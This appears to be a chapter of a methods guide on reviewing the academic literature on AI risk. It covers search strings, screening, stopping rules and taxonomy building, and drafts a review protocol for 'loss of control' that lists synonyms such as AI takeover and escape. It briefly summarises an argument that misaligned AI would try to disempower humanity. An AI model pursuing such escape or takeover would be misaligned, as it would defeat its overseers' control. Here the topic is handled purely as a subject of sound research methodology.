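| Question | What are the risks associated with AGI? | How do academic authors characterise systemic risks of AI? | Which risks does AI safety research address, and which mitigations does it propose? |
| Search terms | Five terms, including "artificial general intelligence" and "strong AI", with words such as "risk", "safety" and "threat" | "Artificial intelligence" and two similar terms, with phrases such as "systemic risk", "existential risk" and "societal impact" | Terms for AI and machine learning, with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and words for stages of a system's life |
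| Sources | Scopus, Web of Science and ACM; journal articles only | Scopus, Web of Science and MyHein, a law database; academic documents, with or without peer review | Scopus and Web of Science, plus citation chasing from 11 influential papers |
| Search date | 26 August 2020 | Not stated; test search in May 2024 | 1 November 2023 |
| Records screened | 97, from 136 found | 1,452, from 1,781 found | 2,783 (2,666 from databases, 117 from citation chasing) |
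| Documents included | 16 | 86 | 383 |
| Main finding | Six categories of risk; few journal articles, half of them philosophical | 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk | Eight types of risk, with "noise and outliers" the largest |

McLean and Uuk share two documents, both from 2019: a paper by Nindler on the United Nations and existential risk, and one by Torres on the possibility and risks of AGI. The most likely reason Uuk and colleagues lack McLean's other 14 is that their search required a phrase such as "existential risk" or "societal impact", which an article about keeping a powerful AI system confined may never contain. Differences in screening probably account for some of the other omissions. All of McLean's articles were in print years before Uuk's search, so dates can't explain the omissions, and both teams used Scopus and Web of Science.

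Uuk and colleagues also included McLean's review and quoted its description of loss of control as evidence. Some of the articles in McLean's review therefore contributed indirectly to the later taxonomy, and the two that are in both reviews contributed twice.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't list all 383 papers in the article, so we can give only a lower bound for their overlap with the others. Their references show that they share at least one paper with McLean (Yampolskiy's 2012 article on confining AI) and at least one with Uuk (Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of responses to catastrophic AGI risk). McLean and colleagues also discuss that survey, but their inclusion criteria ruled out reviews.

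The search terms also influenced the findings. In finance, "systemic risk" means the possible collapse of a whole financial system. Uuk and colleagues say they use the term differently, following the EU AI Act, but a database search for it returns papers using either sense. The included papers on financial stability probably help explain why the 50 sources of risk include "trading capabilities" and the way pattern recognition could worsen financial bubbles. These may well be systemic risks in the EU's sense, but finance was more likely to appear on the list than sectors whose authors describe similar dangers in other words.

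McLean and colleagues treated the small number of articles they found, 16, as a main finding. They concluded that peer-reviewed literature on AGI risk is scarce and worried that policymakers might therefore not take the risk seriously. But they searched with five terms and included only journal articles in English (though their own reference list shows that one of the 16, by Goertzel and Pitt, is a book chapter). They acknowledge that computer scientists normally publish in conference proceedings, which they excluded. They also found no military research, and suggest that it may be secret or may not focus on risk. A third possibility is that military authors write about autonomous weapons and don't use the term AGI.

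All three searches probably predate 2025, so the findings are out of date. Someone starting a review today can still use the lists of terms, and the included and rejected papers would be useful for a pilot.

### What "AI Safety for Everyone" found about the field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew the boldest conclusion of the three. They argue that the breadth of the research they found challenges the view that AI safety is mainly about preventing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Most of the 383 papers they reviewed deal with practical problems, such as classifiers that fail on noisy data or robots that take unsafe actions while learning. They propose treating AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation.

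Their search terms made some of this likely. In statistics and machine learning, a "robust" method copes with noise and outliers, which turned out to be the largest category of risk. "Safe" also has a technical sense. In "safe semi-supervised learning", a phrase in the titles of three of their papers, it usually means that adding unlabelled data won't make a classifier less accurate. These are examples of the jingle fallacy, unless any work on reliability counts as AI safety, which is close to the paper's thesis.

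The search had no terms for "existential risk", "catastrophic" or "extinction". A paper on how AI could end humanity would appear only if its title, abstract or keywords also contained a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The team then excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms, which would remove some work on governance and strategy. A search for machine learning combined with any word beginning "robust" should return far more than the 2,666 records reported from two databases of this size, so the team probably narrowed the search in a way the paper doesn't report.

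Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask readers to interpret their findings with caution because their sources are limited. They say that AI safety research often appears first in preprints, which they covered only through citation chasing, and that they left out forums such as LessWrong, where certain communities discuss the subject. People who worry about extinction tend to publish in these places, so the missing documents probably differ from the included ones on the very point that the claim concerns.

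Suppose, as a made-up example, that 15 of the 383 papers (4%) deal with extinction. If the team added 400 forum posts and laboratory reports, half of them on extinction, the share would rise to 215 of 783 (27%). Nobody knows the real figures, and reviewers would also have to decide whether a forum post should count as much as a journal article.

*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), an article for a technology policy website, presents the review's findings with less caution. Kasirzadeh describes all 383 papers as peer-reviewed, whereas the review says "primarily". She reports that "only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction risk", and uses this to argue for laws aimed at observable failures. She gives the search date and the kinds of outlet covered, but doesn't mention that preprints and forums are missing.

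Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) later widened their sources in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They kept the 383 papers and added 1,397 from 35 laboratories and other organisations and from individual researchers, with a cut-off of 9 July 2025. They then compared these 1,780 papers with 1,770 from two AI ethics conferences. This time they describe AI safety as mainly anticipatory and focused on risks from AI capabilities, while AI ethics has long dealt with injustice and tangible harms.

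The two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other. A risk can be anticipated without threatening extinction, and almost any safety research may look anticipatory next to AI ethics. The later corpus is also newer, and the researchers worked from titles and abstracts. They chose the organisations partly from earlier surveys and included several founded to study catastrophic or existential risk, so this sample may instead lean toward those risks, although they excluded blog posts. Even so, 78% of the later corpus is new material, and the description of the field changed once it was included.

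The 2025 review does support the more modest claim that a large body of peer-reviewed work uses the language of safety and robustness for everyday engineering problems. This is enough to show that people who doubt the existential risks can do AI safety research, but not to say what share of the whole field works on extinction. The data for the 2026 paper are public, so another team could redo the count with a different definition.

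### A protocol entry for "loss of control"

Which documents a review should include depends on its question. If a team wants to know what authors mean by "loss of control", it should include every document that uses the phrase for AI. Selecting documents by a working definition would exclude authors who disagree with that definition, and the team would only confirm its own view. If the team wants to know how loss of control could happen, it needs a definition, and it should include documents that describe the same thing in other words.

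The entry below is for a review of the second kind. Its definition follows the wording in the body of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is broader than the glossary's.

| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Question | In what ways do authors think people could lose control of AI? |
| System | Any AI system, existing or hypothetical |
| Context | Any country, sector or year; chart documents from before 2025 separately |
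| Definition | One or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly |
| Test for screeners | The authors describe at least one way this could happen or has happened; a passing mention is not enough |
| Synonyms | Rogue AI, AI takeover, human disempowerment, uncontrollable AI, containment failure, AI escape |
| Near misses | An operator loses control but someone else can still stop the system; a model disobeys but its developer can retrain or withdraw it; "loss of control" of an aircraft or of eating |

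The team then tests the entry on three borderline papers.

The team includes Scherer's 2016 article on regulating AI in part. In a passage that Uuk and colleagues quote, Scherer distinguishes a loss of "local" control, where the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of "general" control, where no human can. Only general loss fits the definition, so the team charts what he writes about it and records local loss as a near miss.

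Dung's 2024 article on human disempowerment qualifies for inclusion because what it describes meets the definition of loss of control. Dung argues that people will probably build powerful AI systems whose goals differ from their designers', and that such systems would try to disempower humanity. The title uses the term "disempowerment", so a team that searched only for "loss of control" might have missed it.

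Screeners should exclude Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. A model that ignores a user's instructions is still under its developer's control, and the developer can retrain it or take it offline. Screeners could easily include the paper by mistake, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use it as a leading example of research on "lack of control enforcement".

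The last part of the entry is the record of changes. With invented dates and numbers, it might read:

- *2 November 2026, before screening.* Added "human disempowerment" to the synonyms, because the draft search missed Dung's article.
- *23 November 2026, after 300 records and before charting.* Agreed to include cases where people hand over so many decisions that they can't take them back. Two screeners had disagreed about this on nine records. Rescreened all 300 and added six documents, which the team will chart under a separate code so that it can report every count with and without them.

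## Searching and screening when authors use different words

When authors use different terms for the same topic, a database search can miss half the relevant documents. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed published frameworks and taxonomies of AI risk, and only 21 of its first 43 documents came from the database search. A team working on a young topic therefore needs several ways to find documents and some idea of how many it has still missed.

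### From seed papers to a search string

The search starts from seed papers, which the team already knows to be relevant. The team can use the ten documents it read when choosing a method, because they come from ten different groups. It draws its list of rival terms from five of them and keeps the other five to test the search string. If it drew terms from all ten, the string would find nearly all of them, and the test wouldn't show how well the string finds other relevant papers.

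Reviewers join synonyms with OR and concepts with AND. For the loss-of-control protocol in the previous section, a first version could be:

*("artificial intelligence" OR AI OR AGI OR superintelligen\*) AND ("loss of control" OR "losing control" OR rogue OR takeover OR disempower\* OR uncontrollab\*)*

The asterisk stands for any ending, so "disempower\*" covers "disempowered" and "disempowerment". Searching for "takeover" also returns papers on company mergers, and searching for "AI" returns papers on avian influenza. Many databases let users require two words to appear close together, such as "takeover" within three words of "AI", which removes most of the papers on mergers.

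Each concept added to a search string with AND lowers recall. Suppose the synonyms listed for each concept appear in 85% of the relevant abstracts, and whether an abstract matches one concept is independent of whether it matches another. A string with two concepts then finds 72% (0.85²) of the relevant abstracts, and a string with three finds 61%. A third concept is worth adding only if the first two return more results than the team can screen.

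The team then runs the search string and checks the results for its five test papers. If one is missing, the team should look up its title in the same database. If the paper is there, the string lacks a term that would match it. If it isn't, adding synonyms won't help, and the team needs to search another source.

### What each route adds

| Route | What it finds that other routes miss | What it tends to miss |
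| --- | --- | --- |
| Databases such as Scopus | Peer-reviewed work in disciplines the team doesn't follow | Reports, posts and the newest papers |
| Preprint servers | Papers that journals haven't published yet, or never will | Policy papers and laboratory reports |
| Laboratory and institute sites | System cards, risk reports and policy papers | Organisations the team hasn't thought of |
| Forums | New terms, early ideas, and criticism that nobody wrote up as a paper | Authors outside the forum's community |
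| References of included documents | Older work in a different vocabulary | Anything newer than the included documents |
| Later works that cite them | Newer work, including terms coined since | Authors who don't read the included documents |
| Experts | Documents that have just come out, or have a title nobody would search for | Work outside the experts' own circles |

Searching forums early is useful, although most protocols search them late. A term may appear in a post before it appears in a paper, and a team that finds it early can still add it to the database search string.

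Websites and forums rarely let users export results or repeat a search exactly. A review team can list the sites in its protocol, run the same three or four terms on each, read the first 50 results and record the date. The cut-off of 50 is arbitrary but visible to readers. The team should also save a copy of every page it includes, because organisations revise and delete pages.

Citation chasing can find relevant papers that use different words, because authors cite work for its content. A paper on "disempowerment" may cite one on "loss of control" even if no search string would find both. But this only works if authors read one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list disengagement as one of four ways people deal with tensions between AI safety and AI ethics. Where authors ignore the other field, chasing citations from safety papers will seldom lead to an ethics paper on the same problem. The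 team should therefore start from at least one document in each vocabulary it knows of.

Slattery and colleagues sent their preliminary list to the people who wrote the included documents, and to other experts, and asked what the team had overlooked. Sharing the list saves experts from naming documents the team already has. But people who wrote the included documents probably use the same vocabulary as the documents the search found, so a team should also write to a few people who would describe the problem differently.

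Next, the team removes duplicates. Software catches records with the same title or identifier, but AI researchers often publish one piece of work as a preprint, a conference paper, a journal article and a forum post. For example, a 2024 version of the Repository in the journal *AGI* has the subtitle "A Comprehensive Meta-Review, Database, and Taxonomy", while the 2026 version in *Patterns* drops "Comprehensive" and has a different identifier. Exact matching would keep both, so the same work would be counted twice. Comparing first authors and the opening words of titles catches most such cases. The team should chart the latest version and note the date of the earliest, which shows when the idea appeared.

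### The search behind the AI Risk Repository

Slattery and colleagues wanted documents that propose a framework, taxonomy or other classification of risks from AI across several sectors. On 4 April 2024 they searched Scopus and seven preprint servers: arXiv, SSRN, Research Square, medRxiv, TechRxiv, bioRxiv and ChemRxiv. Their Scopus query matched English-language records with at least one term from each of three groups in the title, abstract or keywords.

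| Concept | Terms joined by OR |
| --- | --- |
| AI | "artificial intelligence", ai, "artificial general intelligence", agi |
| Kind of document | framework, taxonom\*, review |
| Danger | risk, harm, hazard |

The middle group is the narrowest. It doesn't contain "typology" or "classification". Slattery and colleagues mention "overview" among their search terms but left it out of the string they print. Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh published a "typology" of the risks of text-to-image models in 2023. The search could find a paper like that only if its abstract or keywords also contained "framework", "taxonomy" or "review". The AI group has no term for machine learning or language models, so the search also couldn't find papers that referred only to "language models".

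The numbers at each step were:

- **Records found:** 17,288 unique records. The databases supplied 13,171, and citation chasing and the first round of expert consultation supplied 4,192, with a small overlap.
- **Titles and abstracts screened:** 7,945. The team never read the other 9,343, because software had ranked them as unlikely to be relevant.
- **Full texts assessed:** 91.
- **Documents included:** 43, of which 21 came from the search, 13 from citation chasing and nine from experts.

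The database search yielded one included document for every 627 records. The other two routes together yielded one for every 191, so a record from them was about three times as likely to be included. Citation chasing started from the 21 documents that the search had found, so the 4,192 records amount to roughly 200 per document. Screening them would still take one person 70 hours at one minute per record.

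The database search missed 22 of the 43 documents. The search string may have lacked the right words, the eight sources may not have held the documents, or the documents may have been among the records that nobody read. Each problem calls for a different remedy. Slattery and colleagues could have found out which applied by looking up the 22 titles among their 13,171 database records, but they report no such check. It takes about an hour, and every review that uses several search routes should include it.

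Slattery and colleagues registered their protocol in April 2024 and later added two exclusion criteria. One excluded documents about a single category of risk, and the other excluded documents about sources of risk or ways of assessing it. They report the change, which is better practice than in the reviews by McLean and Uuk, but they don't report how many documents it removed.

Before screening, two team members independently judged the same 23 randomly chosen records and agreed on 21 (91%). They could still disagree about relevant records, which were so rare that the sample may not have contained any. Only 91 of the 7,945 screened records (about 1.1%) went on to full-text assessment, and at that rate a random sample of 23 contains no such record about three times in four. A pilot on hand-picked papers, like the one in the previous section, avoids this problem.

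### Active learning

The two screeners used ASReview, a free program for active learning, in which software ranks the unread records by how closely they resemble those already marked as relevant. Each time a screener reads the top record and marks it relevant or irrelevant, the software updates the ranking. If this works, nearly all the relevant records appear early and the team can leave the rest unread.

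The difficulty is knowing when to stop, because nobody knows how many relevant records remain. Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), in *The SAFE procedure*, propose that screeners first mark a random sample, such as 1% of the records, to train the software. They suggest drawing it from the oldest, the newest and the intermediate records, since the meaning of terms changes over time. Screeners then continue with the ranked records until they have met all four of these conditions:

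1. They have marked every key paper as relevant. Key papers are documents that the team knew in advance should be included.
2. They have screened at least twice as many records as they estimate to be relevant in the whole set, judging by the random sample.
3. They have screened at least 10% of all records.
4. They have found nothing relevant in the last 50 records, for example.

After that, they switch to a different ranking model to look for records that the first one ranked too low. Finally, they recheck the records they rejected.

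Boetje and van de Schoot presented the draft rules to 26 specialists and users, who considered a minimum percentage combined with a run of 50 irrelevant records "safe and reasonable". They stress that the numbers are only examples. Slattery and colleagues say the four conditions are meant to achieve 95% recall, but a team that meets them can't assume it has reached that figure.

On a narrow topic, the condition based on the estimated number of relevant records has no effect. If a team has 13,000 records and finds one relevant record in a random sample of 130, it estimates that 100 are relevant. It then has to screen twice that number, or 200, but the 10% minimum requires 1,300. The estimate matters only if more than 5% of all records are relevant, which is rare when a search has been broad.

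The Repository team met three of the four conditions. It had screened enough records to meet both minimums and found nothing relevant in the last 50, but only three of its four key papers had appeared. The missing paper was several thousand places further down the ranking. The team switched models, and both screeners then found it within the first two records.

Slattery and colleagues attribute the late paper to a bug in the model, but differences in vocabulary could also explain it. The first model ranked records by their words, giving more weight to unusual ones, so it could easily rank a relevant paper too low if the paper used different words. The replacement used a language model that represents sentences by their meaning, so it can match "humans lose power to AI" with "AI takeover". Slattery and colleagues don't say which paper it was, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

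Either way, the missing key paper was the only sign of a problem. If the team had picked only the other three key papers, it would have met all the conditions. Four key papers are too few to estimate recall precisely, because finding three of them gives a recall of 75% with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 99%. A team that finds all 20 of its 20 key papers can be fairly confident that recall is above 86%, provided the key papers are typical of the relevant documents.

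Key papers often aren't typical. The specialists whom Boetje and van de Schoot consulted warned that experts may name their colleagues' papers, so the procedure uses key papers to check the ranking and not to train it. For an unsettled topic, the list of key papers should include at least two for every rival term.

### Is a run of 50 irrelevant records enough?

On its own, a run of 50 irrelevant records is weak evidence that the team should stop screening. Suppose 0.1% of the remaining records are relevant and they come up in random order. The chance that none of the next 50 is relevant is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, so the team would almost certainly meet the stopping condition whether or not it should stop. The Repository team left 9,343 records unread, and 0.1% of those would be about nine documents.

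If a team screens records in random order, it would need to find about 3,000 irrelevant records in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the remaining records are relevant. After only 50 in a row, it could be 95% confident only that the share is below roughly 6%.

Ranking makes a run of 50 irrelevant records more informative, because the next 50 records should be the most promising ones left. If each has a 5% chance of being relevant, 50 times the average in this example, the chance that none is relevant falls to about 8%. A team that finds none can then reasonably conclude that few relevant records remain. But this depends entirely on the quality of the ranking, and a ranking by words is least reliable for papers that use different words. It may place those papers lower than a random order would. In that case, the team can conclude only that few papers similar to the ones already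 found are left.

Researchers can test a stopping rule on a finished review, where they already know which records are relevant. *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* reports such a test on the titles and abstracts from a scoping review on dementia care. The rule combined a minimum share of records screened with a run of irrelevant ones. The person who had done most of the original screening also screened the records that ASReview presented. This kept the criteria consistent, but the screener may have remembered some of the relevant papers. A rule that passes this test on dementia care could also fail on a topic with less settled terms.

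For AI safety, I would add a step after the software's ranking stops turning up relevant records. The team searches the unread records for each term on its synonym list and screens every match, whatever its rank. If 60 of 9,343 unread records contain "disempower", reading them takes an hour, and a model trained on "loss of control" might have ranked them too low. A random sample of unread records can help catch terms missing from the list, but it has to be large. If a team reads 300 and finds nothing relevant, up to 1% of the remainder could still be relevant, or around 90 records here.

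### Estimating what the search missed

Reviewers can estimate how many relevant papers exist with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. Reviewers use two search routes instead of two catches.

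Suppose a database search finds 30 relevant documents. Several experts who haven't seen the results name 24, of which 12 are among the 30. The search found half of the experts' documents, so its 30 are perhaps half of the total, which would be 60. A standard correction for small numbers gives a slightly lower figure:

(30 + 1) × (24 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 59

The two routes together found 42 different documents (30 + 24 − 12), so estimated recall is 42/59, or about 72%. Because the numbers are small, the rough 95% interval for the total is wide, from 42 to 75, so recall could be anywhere between 56% and 100%.

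The method assumes that finding a document by one route doesn't change the chance of finding it by the other. Separate vocabularies break this assumption, and the resulting error can be in either direction.

If both routes miss the same vocabulary, the recall estimate is too high. Suppose there are 40 further documents whose authors use a term that isn't in the search string and that the experts don't know. The total is then 99 and recall is 42%, but the calculation still gives 72%, because documents that neither route can find don't affect it. Searching two databases with the same string is likely to cause this error.

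The estimate is too pessimistic if each route covers a different vocabulary. In the next example, the search uses AI safety terms, and most of the experts work in AI ethics.

| | Safety vocabulary | Ethics vocabulary | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant documents that exist | 36 | 30 | 66 |
| Found by the search | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Named by the experts | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Found by both | 3 | 2 | 5 |

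The two routes again find 30 and 24 documents, but only five are in both. The formula gives an estimated total of 128 documents and a recall of 38%, although the team has actually found 49 of the 66 documents, or 74%.

A low estimate is therefore a reason to check which documents only one route found. If these documents differ mainly in the terms they use, the team should add those terms to the search string and search again. The team should not rely on a high estimate until someone from another field has looked for missing documents.

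Nobody can make this estimate from the Repository's published split of 21, 13 and nine. The split counts each document only under the route that found it first, and the experts saw the preliminary list before they made suggestions, so the overlap is zero by design. A team that wants an estimate has to ask some experts for suggestions before showing them any list, and record every route that leads to each document.

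### Source choices in two 2026 reviews

Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) used only database searches in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*. Technical debt is the extra work that shortcuts in building software create later. The team searched the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, Scopus and Springer for peer-reviewed papers of more than three pages, published since 2015. They found 1,351 records, removed 115 duplicates, screened the remaining 1,236, read 239 in full and included 60. The account of the method mentions no citation chasing or expert consultation, and the criteria exclude preprints and company reports.

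This is a reasonable choice for technical debt itself, because the term is well established in software engineering and has its own conference, which supplied four of the 60 papers. Some of the abbreviations and synonyms were less well chosen. In machine learning, "TD" also stands for temporal-difference learning, a way of training systems from rewards, and "smell" brings in research on electronic noses. The team rejected 997 records, or 81%, at the title and abstract stage, either as irrelevant or because it couldn't get the full text.

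The search string for Springer was also much shorter than the others and had no "smell" or any term for language models. It mixed AND with OR without brackets, so its results depended on which operator the database applied first. A paper's chance of inclusion therefore depended partly on its publisher.

The choice is harder to defend for the "safety and security" in the title. None of the search strings included a word for safety or security, and the criteria excluded papers that didn't explicitly address technical debt. Tukur and colleagues treat algorithmic bias and feedback loops as forms of technical debt, but most people who study these problems probably never use that term. The review has 26 guidelines on security and eight on safety. That difference may reflect what people who write about technical debt care about, and it doesn't show that engineers know less about safety.

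Tukur and colleagues could have tested their search against earlier reviews. For example, they describe a 2021 mapping study that covered 21 studies of technical debt and related problems in AI systems, and they could have checked how many of those published since 2015 their search retrieved. Any team with an earlier review on its topic can use that review's included documents as test papers.

*AI Risk* (2026), a review in the journal *AI and Ethics* of how scholars understand and study AI risk, supplemented its database search by hand. According to its supplementary material, the reviewers added 14 texts to counter gaps in database indexing, screened them by the same criteria as the other records, and included five. The final set has 81 documents: 60 journal articles, 18 conference papers, two book chapters and one preprint.

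The five additions were only 6% of the 81, but they mattered more than that share suggests. They include the only preprint, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane and 20 co-authors, and the 2024 version of the AI Risk Repository. A reader interested in frontier AI would probably have noticed if either were missing.

The reviewers found some of the 14 added texts through citations and others because people in the wider debate cited them often. Fourteen is very few for systematic citation chasing, since at the Repository's rate of 200 records per document, the 76 database documents would have led to about 15,000 records. The reviewers must therefore have picked promising texts by judgement before the counting began, and nobody can repeat that step. Choosing highly cited texts also favours the vocabulary that is already dominant. Still, the supplement gives the number of additions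 and identifies the five that the review includes, so readers can remove them and see what changes.

The supplement also shows how much screening depends on the exact criterion. A text had to discuss, at least minimally, what it means for something to be a risk, so one that only listed ten prominent risks of AI did not qualify. The reviewers included Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, which Uuk and colleagues rejected for not discussing or describing risks. Both decisions can be right, because the reviewers were looking for discussions of the concept of risk, while Uuk and colleagues were looking for descriptions of particular dangers. A screener told only to "include papers that discuss AI risk" could not have known which of these to look for.

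## Extracting the data and building the categories

After screening, a team has a set of documents that describe similar things in different words. To compare them, it charts each one in a table and then sorts the entries into categories. The sorting needs as much care as the search, because different categories can change which topics look common or rare.

### Designing the charting form

According to QUT Library's *Step 5 Data extraction*, JBI's suggested fields begin with author, year, country of origin, aims, and population and sample size. These fields suit health studies better than forum posts. For an AI topic, the team can usually replace the population with the kind of AI system, and should add the type of document and the date of the version it read.

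The team also has to decide what one row represents. One row per document is enough for a review of who publishes on a topic. A review of definitions or risks needs one row for each definition or risk, because a single document may contain dozens. For the AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents, or about 23 per document.

Here is one invented row for the review of loss of control, using the protocol from earlier.

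| Field | Entry | How the team fills it in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document | D014, forum post, version of 3 March 2026 | Copies |
| Author's term | "Gradual handover" | Copies |
| Author's wording | "Agencies keep delegating decisions until nobody can take them back." | Copies |
| Place in document | Section 2, paragraph 4 | Copies |
| Reviewer's category | People hand over decisions | Judges |
| System | Hypothetical | Judges |
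| Support | Argument only | Judges |
| Coder and date | AB, 12 January 2027 | Records |

The team should copy terms, definitions and central claims word for word, because even a careful summary can change the meaning. For example, *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (Hagendorff, 2024) reviews the ethics of AI that generates text, images and other content. The MIT AI Risk Repository's summary, *Mapping the ethics of generative AI* (2024), describes the subject as "general artificial intelligence", and its opening line gives the paper the title of another document, one about the United Nations. These errors are on a web page and may not have affected the database, but anyone who charted the type of AI from that summary would have recorded the wrong type.

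The protocol should also state which parts of a document the team takes data from. *A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis*, a review of people's views on taking drugs and supplements to prevent cancer, took data only from results sections, which helps to keep out speculation. A team collecting definitions would have to look in introductions and glossaries instead.

### Why the author's wording needs its own column

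Slattery and colleagues give "privacy" as an example of one word used for two risks. One author uses it to mean a model leaking sensitive information from its training data, and another to mean freedom from government surveillance. If the team records only "privacy" in its table, it will count the two risks as one. If it records only its own categories, "data leak" and "surveillance", readers can't see that both authors used the same word or check the decision to separate the two risks.

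Having both columns also makes it easier for the team to revise its categories. If it has put 60 entries under "privacy" and later decides to separate leaks from surveillance, it can re-sort them in an hour by reading the copied passages, instead of having to find and reread every document.

The team should also decide how far coders may go beyond the author's words. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its author presented it and tried not to guess what the author meant. This makes coding more consistent but leaves many entries without a clear answer. They couldn't classify 30% of the risks they coded by cause as either intentional or unintentional.

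### Piloting the form

JBI's *10.2.7 Data extraction* advises reviewers to try the extraction form on two or three sources, with at least two people taking part. For *Intraprofessional workplace learning in postgraduate medical education*, two people independently tested the form on ten random articles. For an AI safety topic, the mix of documents probably matters more than the number. A form that works for three journal articles may fail on a system card, where the relevant result could be in a chart with no definition nearby. A better pilot includes at least one journal article, one laboratory report, one policy paper and one forum post.

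The two people then compare their tables field by field. They should rewrite a field if they interpreted it differently, and delete it if neither can say how the review would use the answer. JBI allows reviewers to add fields later if they find useful information they hadn't expected. The team then has to go back and fill in the new field for documents it has already charted, or readers may mistake the blanks for findings.

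### Three ways to build categories

Reviewers can start without categories and create a code whenever they meet a new idea. Hagendorff read 179 papers this way, coding the text paragraph by paragraph. In a second round, he rechecked the coded passages, merged similar codes and grouped them under broader headings. He ended up with 378 normative issues (questions of what ought to be, including harms, benefits and policy recommendations) in 19 topic areas.

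This approach can pick up unexpected topics. Hagendorff notes that earlier reviews of AI ethics guidelines kept finding the same seven principles: transparency, fairness, security, safety, accountability, privacy and beneficence. If he had sorted the newer literature into those categories, hallucinations (false statements that a model generates) and copyright would have had no obvious place. But another reader might have chosen different categories, and Hagendorff acknowledges some subjectivity, as well as overlaps between topics such as safety and alignment.

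Reviewers can take their categories from an existing framework, such as a theory, standard or taxonomy, and sort the entries into them. This is quick, and readers can compare the results of reviews that use the same framework. Ziosi and colleagues, for example, organised their review by the stages of risk management in international standards. But when an entry fits none of the categories, reviewers have to put it in the nearest one or under "other".

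**Best-fit framework synthesis.** Reviewers start from an existing framework, set aside whatever doesn't fit, and change the framework to make room for it. Carroll, Booth and colleagues (2013), in *"Best fit" framework synthesis*, demonstrated the steps in a review of employees' views on efforts to reduce smoking at work:

1. They searched for existing models as systematically as for studies, and found five relevant ones.
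2. They merged the models into one list of themes and wrote a definition for each, because an earlier project had suggested that coders could read the same label differently.
3. Three reviewers piloted the form on two studies. Two of them then independently coded all 15 studies against the list.
4. They looked for patterns in the findings that didn't fit and added six themes. Most concerned employers' duties and the details of the programmes, which general theories of health behaviour barely cover.
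5. They compared the result with the starting list, looked for contradictory evidence, and checked what would change without the three poorly reported studies. No theme would have disappeared.

Framework synthesis and the best-fit method are not sharply distinct. *Can we Build on Social Movement Theories*, for example, describes framework synthesis itself as mostly top-down with some room for new themes. A methods section should therefore state what the team did with entries that didn't fit, whatever the team calls its method.

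Carroll and colleagues expect the method to work well in health because general theories of behaviour apply to most health decisions. AI safety has no theory that applies as widely. A team can still use the method if a published framework covers a good part of its topic, which it can check by sorting 50 entries from the pilot into the framework's categories. If more than half don't fit (an arbitrary limit), building categories from the data would probably take no longer than repairing the framework.

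### The Repository's two taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues used the best-fit method and needed two starting frameworks, because the documents classified risks in two ways. Some sorted risks by cause, such as whether someone built an AI system to be dangerous or made a mistake. Others sorted them by the kind of harm, such as discrimination or fraud. A single list can't easily do both, because discrimination can result from a biased designer or from incomplete data, and "human error" covers too many harms to be useful on its own.

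The combination shows that the two uses of "privacy" often refer to risks with different causes. In the final scheme, leaks belong under "compromise of privacy" and mass surveillance under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". Risks in the leak category were most often described as something an AI system does unintentionally (42%), while 68% of those in the surveillance category were described as things people do on purpose. A developer might address leaks by changing how it trains a model, but that would do little to stop a government from watching its citizens.

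Slattery and colleagues developed the Causal Taxonomy from Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of the ways AI could become dangerous, which they chose because it was highly cited, simple, comprehensive and well defined. Yampolskiy's taxonomy has eight pathways, each combining one of two times (before or after deployment) with one of four causes (deliberate action, mistakes, the environment, or the AI system itself, independently).

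Coders found "cause" too broad, since it could include both intent and timing. The team replaced it with "actor", and later with "entity", after an expert objected that a tool isn't an actor. In the final version, coders record three things about each risk:

- **Entity:** a human, an AI system or other
- **Intent:** intentional, unintentional or other
- **Timing:** before deployment, after deployment or other

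The team coded 1,480 of the 1,725 risks (86%) this way. Of the remaining 245, 136 gave too little information and 87 didn't meet its definition of a risk. One discarded entry was Hagendorff's topic "Governance - Regulation", which is a legitimate issue in a review of ethics but doesn't describe a danger.

Simplifying the categories also removed a useful distinction. An earlier draft had separate codes for risks with both internal and external causes and for risks with an unclear cause. In the final version, "other" covers both risks that arise from the interaction of people and AI and risks whose source is unclear. This category accounts for 20% of the coded risks, but the total doesn't show how many are of each kind. The team kept the authors' wording, so anyone who needs the breakdown can recode these risks.

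The Domain Taxonomy started from Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy of language model risks. The team chose this earlier taxonomy because it was comprehensive and, together with related papers by the same group, among the most cited in the review.

| Version | What changed | Domains | Subdomains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weidinger and colleagues (2022) | Starting point | 6 | 20 |
| After coding 100 risks | Added a domain for AI capability and safety, and subdomains for security, competition between developers and governance failure | 7 | 24 |
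| After another 100 | Reworded labels that applied only to language models; merged or dropped some subdomains | 7 | 22 |
| After the remaining 577 | Separated AI pursuing its own goals from AI having dangerous capabilities | 7 | 23 |
| Published in 2026 | Added risks from several AI systems interacting | 7 | 24 |

Slattery and colleagues coded 1,506 risks (87%) by domain. They also published their reasons for most of their changes to the taxonomy, which is rare. However, they don't explain why "lethal autonomous weapons" is no longer a subdomain, though another subdomain's description now includes these weapons. Their log also ends before they added risks from interacting AI systems.

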